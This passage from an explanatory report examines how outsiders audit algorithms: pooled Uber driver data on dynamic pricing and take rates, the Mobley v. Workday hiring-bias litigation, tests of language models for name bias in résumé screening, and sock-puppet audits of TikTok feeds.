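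Records from a company's own systems avoid some of the problems of screenshots. When Consumer Reports had volunteers compare Uber fares, Uber objected that a screenshot's timestamp is accurate only to the minute, while fares can change within seconds, an objection it can't make to its own logs. But Uber still decides which fields to release, and drivers have struggled to get the records. Fortune (2020) quoted a drivers' union as saying that Uber had blocked its members' requests for years and refused "any collective approach". Binns and colleagues say that getting an answer often takes a lawyer or a complaint to a regulator.

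### Working out the take rate on one trip

Uber's files don't give each trip an ID that also appears in the payment records, so the researchers matched trips to payments by time. In an invented example, the trips table shows a journey with an "original fare" of £24.00, and the payments table shows £15.60 going to the driver at the matching time. The take rate is

$$\frac{24.00 - 15.60}{24.00} = 35\%$$

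At the old 25% rate, Uber would have kept £6.00 of this fare instead of £8.40.

Suppose the passenger also had a £4 discount from Uber. Uber subtracts promotions from its share in the weekly figures it gives drivers, which would leave it £4.40, or 18% of the full fare. The researchers didn't subtract them, because Uber chose to offer the discount and the full fare reflects what it thinks the trip is worth. Both methods are defensible, and the driver gets £15.60 either way, but Uber's published averages and the study's measure slightly different things.

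The study also has no take rates for the year immediately before dynamic pricing. In February 2022 the "original fare" field stopped showing what the passenger paid, and it started showing it again only when dynamic pricing arrived a year later.

### Hourly pay and waiting time

Drivers' hourly pay depends on whether waiting time is counted. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's finding that Uber drivers are workers, and that their working time includes waiting for a request with the app on. Uber still pays drivers only for the time between accepting a trip and dropping the passenger off. The study calculated hourly pay with and without waiting time, adjusting for inflation but not subtracting drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

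| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work (the tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The share of working time that Uber pays for, found by dividing the first row by the second, fell from about 60% to 53%. That change alone would have cut hourly pay on the tribunal's definition by about £2.56, out of a total fall of £3.14. So longer waits seem to account for roughly four-fifths of the drop, and lower pay while driving for the rest. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

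The 3% fall also depends on the measure of inflation. The researchers used the Retail Prices Index, which showed UK inflation at 9.7% in 2023, compared with 7.3% on the more widely used Consumer Prices Index. With the lower figure, most of the 3% fall would probably disappear, but the 14% fall would still be about 12%. The case that drivers became worse off therefore depends on counting waiting time.

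### What Uber keeps

After dynamic pricing, Uber's mean take rate was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. The mean can be lower than the median because Uber sometimes pays the driver more than the passenger paid, which makes its take rate negative. For example, take rates of 40%, 33%, 29%, 28% and −5% on five trips have a mean of 25% and a median of 29%. On some trips in the study, Uber kept more than half the fare.

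Uber also tended to take a larger percentage of higher fares, so averaging the percentages across trips understates its share of total fares. If Uber keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, the average is 25%, but it has kept £15.50 of the £50, or 31%.

The study calculated what Uber keeps after paying the driver, for each hour the driver is on a trip. This rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. The study does not say whether it adjusted these figures for inflation, and consumer prices rose by roughly 20% between the two periods. It also reports that Uber's commission was only 20% in the first year of the earlier period. Inflation and this low starting commission could together explain much of the increase. The calculation also assumes that Uber's other costs stayed stable, although Uber became liable for VAT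 on UK rides after the Supreme Court ruling.

The firmest finding is that Uber's take rate varies, from below zero to above 50%. Uber used to take a fixed percentage, so this variation must come from the new system.

### Winners, losers and predictability

The researchers had records from before and after the change for 114 drivers. These drivers' average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less per hour and 21 earning more. The overall average partly obscured this drop because it also included new drivers with higher pay.

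The evidence that inequality grew is weaker. The study divides the 114 drivers into those whose pay rose and those whose pay fell, and shows that the two groups had similar pay before the change and different pay afterwards. But groups sorted by how their pay changed will move apart even if the changes were random. Repeating the comparison for two earlier years would show how much of the gap is unusual. The gap also narrowed towards the end of 2024, as it would if part of it was due to chance.

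To test whether drivers could still predict their pay, the team trained linear regression models on one year's trips and used them to predict another year's pay. The models drew on more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the actual pay for trip $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average pay. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

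| Year used for training | Year predicted | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The researchers take the collapse in 2023 as a sign that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience of the old system much less useful. But in their own results, a model trained on 2017 trips predicts 2023 pay quite well, and one trained on 2019 trips predicts 2024 pay even better. That would be surprising if the link between a trip and its pay had changed that much. A score of −54 looks more like a technical failure, perhaps because a variable changed meaning, as the "original fare" field did in 2022. The test gives little support to drivers who say their pay has become unpredictable, but it doesn't refute them, because they can't see many of the variables the models used.

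In *The human price of dynamic pay*, Tim Sharp of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, treats this result as settled. He writes that predictability "collapsed" and that drivers doing the same work seem to get different pay because of personalised decisions. The interviews in that report are better evidence for the loss of predictability than for the differences in pay. One driver who joined Uber in 2016 could once put a trip's mileage and time into a spreadsheet and calculate the exact pay.

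The study doesn't show personalised pay. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, so some of the difference may come from their own choices. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working on targeting trips to drivers based on their "behavioral patterns". A later Computer Weekly article is headlined *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*. To settle the question, outsiders would need records of what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

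### Was dynamic pricing the cause?

The 258 drivers were volunteers from about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people with a grievance against Uber were probably more likely to sign up. The volunteers were also younger than average, with 58% under 40 compared with 32% of London's private-hire drivers. These differences affect the estimates of pay levels more than the estimates of changes over time, because each driver's pay in 2023 is compared with the same driver's pay in 2022. But drivers whose pay had just fallen had more reason to ask for their data, which would exaggerate the fall.

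The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. This matters because longer waits explain most of the fall in hourly pay, and recruiting more drivers would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The cause may therefore be recruitment rather than the pay algorithm, though drivers can still reasonably blame Uber, which controls its own recruitment and doesn't pay for waiting.

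Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London months before some other parts of the country, so an auditor could use those places as a control and compare changes in drivers' pay over the same weeks. If hourly pay fell by £3 in London and by £2 in a city still on the old system, the new system would account for about £1 of London's fall, provided pay in the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This would require data from more drivers outside London and the exact date of the change in each city, which Uber hasn't published.

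Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also said its average share had been stable for several years, which is consistent with the study's mean of 25%. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports Uber's further argument that UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period a year earlier. That total would also rise if more people drove or if they worked longer hours, so it doesn't refute a claim about hourly pay. Uber could settle the matter by publishing hourly pay for all its UK drivers.

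Worker Info Exchange has also claimed more than the evidence supports. According to TaxiPoint, the organization estimated that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in pay in the year to March 2025, based on a rise in Uber's global commission from 20% to 30%. But the UK commission had already reached 25% before dynamic pricing, and the drivers' own data shows no rise in the mean take rate.

### Screenshots, payroll accounts and credit files

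Other groups have pooled workers' or consumers' records in different ways. In 2020, the American grocery delivery company Shipt replaced a simple pay formula with an undisclosed one. Workers then texted screenshots of their pay receipts to a program called the Shipt Calculator, which read the figures and compared them with the old formula. The comparison showed that some workers earned more under the new system and others less, which no single worker could have known. The tool needed no cooperation from Shipt, but it relied on what the company chose to put on receipts, so it would be of little use for calculating take rates if receipts don't include the customer's price.

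Researchers and a drivers' union in Colorado built FairFare to estimate the share of fares that ride-hailing apps keep. Drivers gave it access to their trip records through a commercial service that connects to their work accounts. Over 18 months it collected records of more than 76,000 trips from only 45 drivers, so its data are much better for studying how pay varies between trips than between drivers. Its political effect was clearer than that of the Oxford study. Organisers said it helped shape and pass a 2024 Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers more about fares and trips. Most American drivers have no equivalent of the European right of access, though the FTC is asking ride-hailing companies about individualised pay as part of a current study.

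The German project OpenSCHUFA used access requests before the Uber study did. In 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to request their files from Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, and upload them. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 files and found that Schufa rated some people as a higher risk even though they had no record of missed payments. But the contributors were not a representative sample, and the files didn't show how the scores were calculated, so the project never reconstructed the formula. Uber's files were more useful because they contained the amounts drivers wanted to compare.

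### Access to the reasons for a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 gives people a right to their records and, for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Uber's European business is based in Amsterdam, so British drivers took their case to the Dutch courts. They lost on most points in 2021 and appealed.

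On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour in two cases against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. It held that Uber's systems for allocating trips and setting fares made automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, so Uber had to explain the main factors in those decisions and their weight. Ola had to explain systems such as its fraud scores and earnings profiles. The court held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding this information altogether. In the case about deactivated accounts, it found that Uber's human review of some dismissals was little more than symbolic.

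The EU Court of Justice set out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to know, in intelligible terms, which personal data went into the score and how. The company could not meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula, but it might by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

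This ruling could help outside auditors a good deal. If Uber had to tell a driver how much a higher acceptance rate would have changed an offer, it would be giving the result of an experiment that drivers can't run themselves. Pooling hundreds of such answers might show which factors matter most. But the ruling concerned a credit score, and companies will probably argue about how much detail they must give for each of thousands of small pay decisions. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

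Regulators have also begun to enforce Article 22. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically suspending or closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 when its software suspected fraud or customers' ratings were too low (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and did not concern pay. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court had issued a final decision by October 2026.

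### The collective claim over dynamic pay

Drivers' pooled records are now evidence in a lawsuit over pay. Worker Info Exchange International, a Dutch foundation, sent Uber a formal warning in November 2025 (ETUC, *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm*, 2025). It has since filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court (Richardson, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, 2026).

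WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the published extract of the summons, describes a collective action covering anyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland or Romania. The foundation argues that Uber sets pay and allocates trips by unlawful automated decisions, trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis, and sent that data to the United States without proper safeguards. It wants Uber to stop making these decisions and training algorithms on drivers' data, destroy the data used for both, and compensate drivers.

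To estimate the losses, the foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera, which used trip data from access requests. In its preliminary report, 66.7% of the UK drivers in the data had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, and 48% of the Dutch drivers had lost an average of €7,508. These averages cover only the drivers who lost income. If the other UK drivers had broken even, the average loss across the whole UK group would be about £3,560, and any gains would reduce it further. Averaging only the drivers who lost makes sense for calculating compensation, but it can't show that dynamic pay lowers drivers' income overall, because the result will always be a loss.

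The foundation also has to connect the losses to the breach. Uber could argue that weaker demand or more drivers reduced pay, or that a lawful system with human review would have set the same rates. It may also argue that Article 22's exception for automated decisions necessary for a contract applies, because no person could price every trip in real time. The foundation says no exception applies, and it can point out that Uber used to pay by a simple formula based on time and distance.

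Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex. The litigation funder Innsworth Capital is paying for the case in return for up to 25% of any compensation, or 22.5% for union members (Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*). The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that Dutch collective actions usually take several years and that many brought under the current rules, in force since 2020, have yet to reach the merits. No court seems to have ruled on any part of the drivers' claim by late 2026.

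## Rejected job applicants and AI hiring software

Uber drivers know what each trip paid, and in Europe they can demand the records behind it, but a rejected job applicant in the United States usually has only the application, the rejection email and the time between the two. Many employers buy software that scores, ranks or screens applicants, but applicants seldom learn the result or whether the employer used the software.

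Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. *Mobley v. Workday* shows how much an applicant can achieve with evidence from his own rejections.

### What a rejection shows

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes Mobley's account of how he applied for jobs. He would find a job on a site such as LinkedIn, follow the link to a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and submit his résumé. The résumé listed his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, so software could in principle have inferred his race and approximate age. He says he once applied for a customer service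 job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

The timing suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that AI assessed it. The platform might have automatically applied a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence.

The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which were over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and over 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If Mobley had a 7.6% chance of an offer each time, and each decision was independent, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 0.04% ($0.924^{100}$). With a 2% chance, it would be 13%. Mobley can't know which figure is closer to his actual chance,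 because he doesn't know who else applied or how well qualified they were.

The decisions weren't independent either, since anything in his résumé that led one employer to reject him could have led the next to do the same. People with unusually long runs of rejections are also more likely to sue, so among millions of applicants, some with such runs will go to court even if the software is fair.

### Workday as the employers' agent

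Workday mainly argued that it sells software and doesn't hire anyone for its customers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he then added more detail about his applications and rejections. Lin allowed the central claims to proceed in July 2024.

US employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet maker, which takes no part in the decision when an employer uses its product to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. Mobley alleged that Workday's software participates in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

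At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable without agent liability.

To claim disparate impact, Mobley had to allege a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them. Lin found all three plausible, based on the number and timing of the rejections and his allegations about biased training data. She compared his record to more than 100 qualified applicants with his traits all failing at one employer. That comparison is generous to Mobley because a hundred different people would differ in their experience and in how well they wrote their résumés, while any weakness in his résumé would recur in every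 application. But Lin was deciding only whether the claim was plausible if his allegations were true.

She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Mobley can ask to restore the claim if discovery, the court-ordered exchange of evidence, reveals intent.

The ruling doesn't relieve employers of responsibility. Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring software, told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk, not the vendor (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). After Lin's ruling, the vendor may bear it too.

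### What only the company's records can show

Four other people over 40 joined Mobley, each saying they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success. On 16 May 2025, Lin let them invite others to join an age-discrimination collective, a group lawsuit that covers only people who opt in. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the collective to people aged 40 or over who have applied since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received this result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant.

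An applicant can't confirm any of these three conditions from a rejection email. The table compares what the plaintiffs knew with what more they could learn through discovery.

| Question | What the applicants knew | What company records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI assess the application? | Some rejections came quickly or at night | Whether the employer had turned on the AI features |
| What was the result? | Nothing | The score or ranking |
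| Did it affect the decision? | They got no interview | Whether the employer received the score and how it used it |
| Did older applicants do worse? | Their own ages and results | Other applicants' results, with graduation year as a rough guide to age |

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, identifies the skills in a job posting and an application and rates how well they match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have turned on AI features, and that it can retrieve an applicant's rating with the customer's consent. Its contracts restrict its access to applicants' personal data but make an exception for court orders. Applicants can therefore use a lawsuit to obtain records that they couldn't get by submitting more applications.

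Workday argued that there was no common policy to challenge, because employers choose which features to use. Lin answered that the collective covered only people whose applications the AI had assessed. She left the question of whether the AI works the same way for everyone until after discovery. Her order's immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify potential members. In July 2025, she extended the collective to people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

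In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss further claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that these claims concern disability discrimination and California employment law. On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action, which, unlike a collective action, can include people who have not opted in.

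Workday opposed class certification on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday also says the three features now in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data. These arguments matter more than they did in 2025 because Judge Lin will now assess how similar the members are using evidence rather than allegations. The certification hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

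### Testing with identical résumés

In a résumé test, such as the Boston and Chicago experiment that preceded Sweeney's study, the applications differ only in a name or another signal of race, sex or age. This avoids the main weakness of Mobley's evidence.

In a much larger version, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies between 2019 and 2021. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested each employer's whole hiring process, and probably only some of the companies used screening software, so the result doesn't show what the software contributed.

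Researchers can test a language model directly, as often as their budget for queries allows. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They used more than 500 résumés and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and varied the names on the résumés. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how often the models significantly favoured a group, not by how much, so they don't show how far a name lowers someone's chance of an interview.

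In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had five chatbot models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores than white men. If employers used a cut-off score to decide whom to hire, these differences would change a candidate's chances of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that telling models not to discriminate removed bias in simple tests, but not in tests with realistic details such as a company description and a limit on how many candidates could advance. In the realistic tests, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Even the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the task, so a finding about one model in one setting is a poor guide to another. Newer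 models have appeared since these tests.

### Why a model test is not a product test

A vendor may remove names before the model processes a résumé, or use the model only to list skills. If Candidate Skills Match compares only skills, swapping names might not change the result, but changing how an older applicant describes their experience might. Some products don't process résumés at all. Employers also choose their own settings and cut-offs.

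An auditor could test the product itself by sending matched applications to real employers that use it. But the auditor would see only rejections and interview invitations, not scores, and usually couldn't tell which features each employer had turned on. The applications would also waste recruiters' time.

Auditors can see more of how a hiring tool behaves if they have a customer account. In 2022, Alene Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that claim to predict personality from documents such as résumés. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. This is a serious fault in a hiring tool, because the file format is unrelated to the applicant's personality, but it doesn't show discrimination.

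The bias may remain even if, as vendors often reply, an employer makes the final decision. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time.

### Four million real applications

The best recent evidence about a product in use comes from Bommasani and colleagues' study, often called the Stanford study. The vendor, pymetrics, gave the researchers internal data, so the study isn't an outside audit in the usual sense. Their agreement allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information from the paper but not to block its findings. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

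Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. On average, 42% of applicants to a position scored below 0.5, which the study counts as "do not recommend". With about 2,400 applications per position, an employer is unlikely to look at these applicants again.

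Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 90%, well above the 80% warning threshold. The company's own researchers had earlier reported similarly reassuring figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then compared the groups within each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's recommendation rate was below 80% of the most-recommended group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

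After the correction, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants and 47 of 883 (5.3%) against Asian applicants. The same method flagged only 4 of 877 positions for white applicants, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the pattern.

If the software had recommended Black applicants to the flagged positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, or 7.5% of all the applications Black people submitted. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320, or 3.8%. Fortune (2026) led with the finding that more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the flagged positions, which is not the share that the software wrongly rejected.

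### How a pooled rate hides gaps

In an invented example, a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 1,080 of 1,800 (60%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 1,140 of 2,000 (57%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 0.95 |

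The software fails the 80% test for each job but easily passes when the auditor pools the two. This happens because 90% of the Black applicants, but only half of the white applicants, applied for the warehouse job, where the software recommends most people. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job, so comparing applicants within each job can protect a vendor as well.

Bana, a co-author of the study, gave Dunham a different example, in which a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so the two errors cancel out in the average. She said this was roughly the pattern they found.

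Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. The table shows some of the study's results for Black applicants. Its ratios seem to be averages of the ratios for individual positions, which would explain why the overall figure is 0.84 rather than 0.90.

| Occupation | Positions tested | Average ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
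| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| All positions | 772 | 0.84 | 10.6% |

The study has several limits. About 60% of applicants didn't give their race. The researchers applied an American standard to applicants from around the world, and London was the most common city in the data. They couldn't tell whether the games predict good work, and an employer might justify a gap by showing that they do. Stanford (2026) adds that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. Results from a game-based system may not apply to software that reads résumés.

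If the effects of Workday's tools vary as much between positions as the study found at pymetrics, that would support Workday's argument that its customers' applicants don't belong in one lawsuit. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, though Workday says the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI. However, the study measured gaps by race and sex, and the existing collective concerns age. Lin has also accepted that statistics for the whole group could prove disparate impact even if some employers show none.

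### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also looked at people who applied for several jobs through pymetrics. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and employers sometimes share a model. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions were independent, about 3% would get none at the average rejection rate of 41.8% ($0.418^4$). Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation.

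For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the test of 108 companies and found that its rejections fitted the pattern expected if companies decided independently. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from relying on one vendor. But the fake applicants had similar qualifications by design, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants' qualifications vary, and a weak candidate may be rejected everywhere even if every employer decides independently. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicants' quality.

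Shared software makes a long run of rejections harder to interpret. If several employers use the same assessment, five rejections may be one judgment repeated five times. That could seriously harm the applicant, but it isn't evidence of discrimination by race or age.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to give applicants some information without a lawsuit. Since July 2023, it has required employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The summary gives selection rates by sex and race or, for tools that produce scores, the share of each group that scored above the overall median, along with the ratios between groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, and applicants don't get their own scores. It also doesn't cover age or disability, so it would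 be of little use to the applicants suing Workday for age discrimination.

The published ratios can miss the kind of gap the Stanford study found. Figures pooled across employers would have shown no problem with pymetrics. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers for one audit, and Bommasani and colleagues say its worked example appears to merge all of that data. They recommend measuring each position separately, which would make the summaries much more useful.

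In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for disclosures under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

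Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has hardly looked for them. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in a California state court. They are trying to use credit-reporting law to obtain individual records. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person fits a job. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates or its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media.

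The plaintiffs argue that these assessments are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers employment background checks. If they are right, an employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and must provide a copy before using it to reject them. The applicant could then dispute any errors. The claim doesn't require proof of discrimination, so it avoids the statistical problems in Mobley's case and doesn't depend on federal agencies' willingness to enforce disparate-impact rules.

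Applicants can ask a reporting agency for their file, but the law doesn't require the agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors". The copy of the report that an employer must provide before rejecting an applicant would be more useful than the file if it includes the score the employer saw.

An applicant couldn't tell from one score how the software treated anyone else. But if thousands of applicants received their reports, they could pool them, as the Uber drivers pooled their trip records, and compare the scores of different groups applying for the same job. They would also need a way to recruit people who got the job, because the law requires this copy only when an employer is about to turn someone down.

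## Test accounts on TikTok and X, run by scripts and by AI agents

Anyone can open an account on TikTok or X, so auditors can test their feeds with sock puppets, which are accounts whose profile and behaviour the auditors control, instead of finding affected people and asking for their records. Auditors have mostly run these accounts with fixed scripts, but some now let a language model decide what each account does.

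### How a feed audit works

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier tests of TikTok's For You page, the feed of recommended videos that users see when they open the app. The team created a new account for each bot, with a random name, email address and birth date, and used a proxy server to make its traffic appear to come from a chosen country. The bot then logged in, scrolled through 250 videos and recorded each one's title, hashtags, creator and popularity. It did this four times, about a day apart, to give TikTok time to adjust the feed.

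The accounts ran in pairs. One was a control, and the other differed in a single respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked them. Even identical accounts see different videos, so the team also ran an identical pair. If identical accounts shared 40% of their videos, for example, and an American and a German account shared 10%, location would explain the 30-point drop but not the rest of the mismatch.

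In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman found that following a creator affected the feed more than anything else they tested. About three years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its software in the meantime. But Mosnar's team also used European data protection law to request TikTok's records on their bots, and these suggested that TikTok hadn't always taken the bots' likes and follows into account, which could also explain the difference. Following didn't seem to work on the website even for accounts that weren't bots. Few auditors request such records, and without them they can't be sure that the platform registered what their accounts did.

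### Where scripted accounts fall short

Scripted accounts behave very differently from people. The bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) watched about 500 videos a day for a week and showed interest only in gaming, food or both. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls for unwanted topics, notes that its accounts never liked, shared or commented on a video, and that they kept rejecting one topic without taking up another. A real user who is tired of a topic may start watching something else, which also changes the feed.

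A crude script can show that TikTok responds to watch time, but it can't show what a typical teenager sees. Real users' records are better for that. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) combined five bots with the histories of 347 people, who had obtained their data from TikTok and donated it. But researchers can't use donated data to isolate the effect of age, because they can't change a donor's age and repeat the same month.

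Scripts can also vary profile and behaviour at the same time. If an auditor makes a "young" account that watches gaming videos and an "older" one that watches the news, the feeds will differ, but the auditor can't tell whether TikTok responded to the age or to the viewing. To separate the two, the auditor has to give both accounts the same rule for choosing what to watch.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

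The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bans showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok complies. In December 2025 the team ran pairs of accounts, one registered as aged 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest, appeared to be in Germany, and ran at the same time for an hour a day over ten days. The analysis covers three pairs, one each for beauty, fitness and gaming. The team dropped a fourth pair, for politics, because its software labelled political videos poorly.

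Each account spent a day searching for its topic before the test began. During the test, the language model GPT-4.1 classified each recommended video as on or off topic, based on the video's title and description. The account watched on-topic videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

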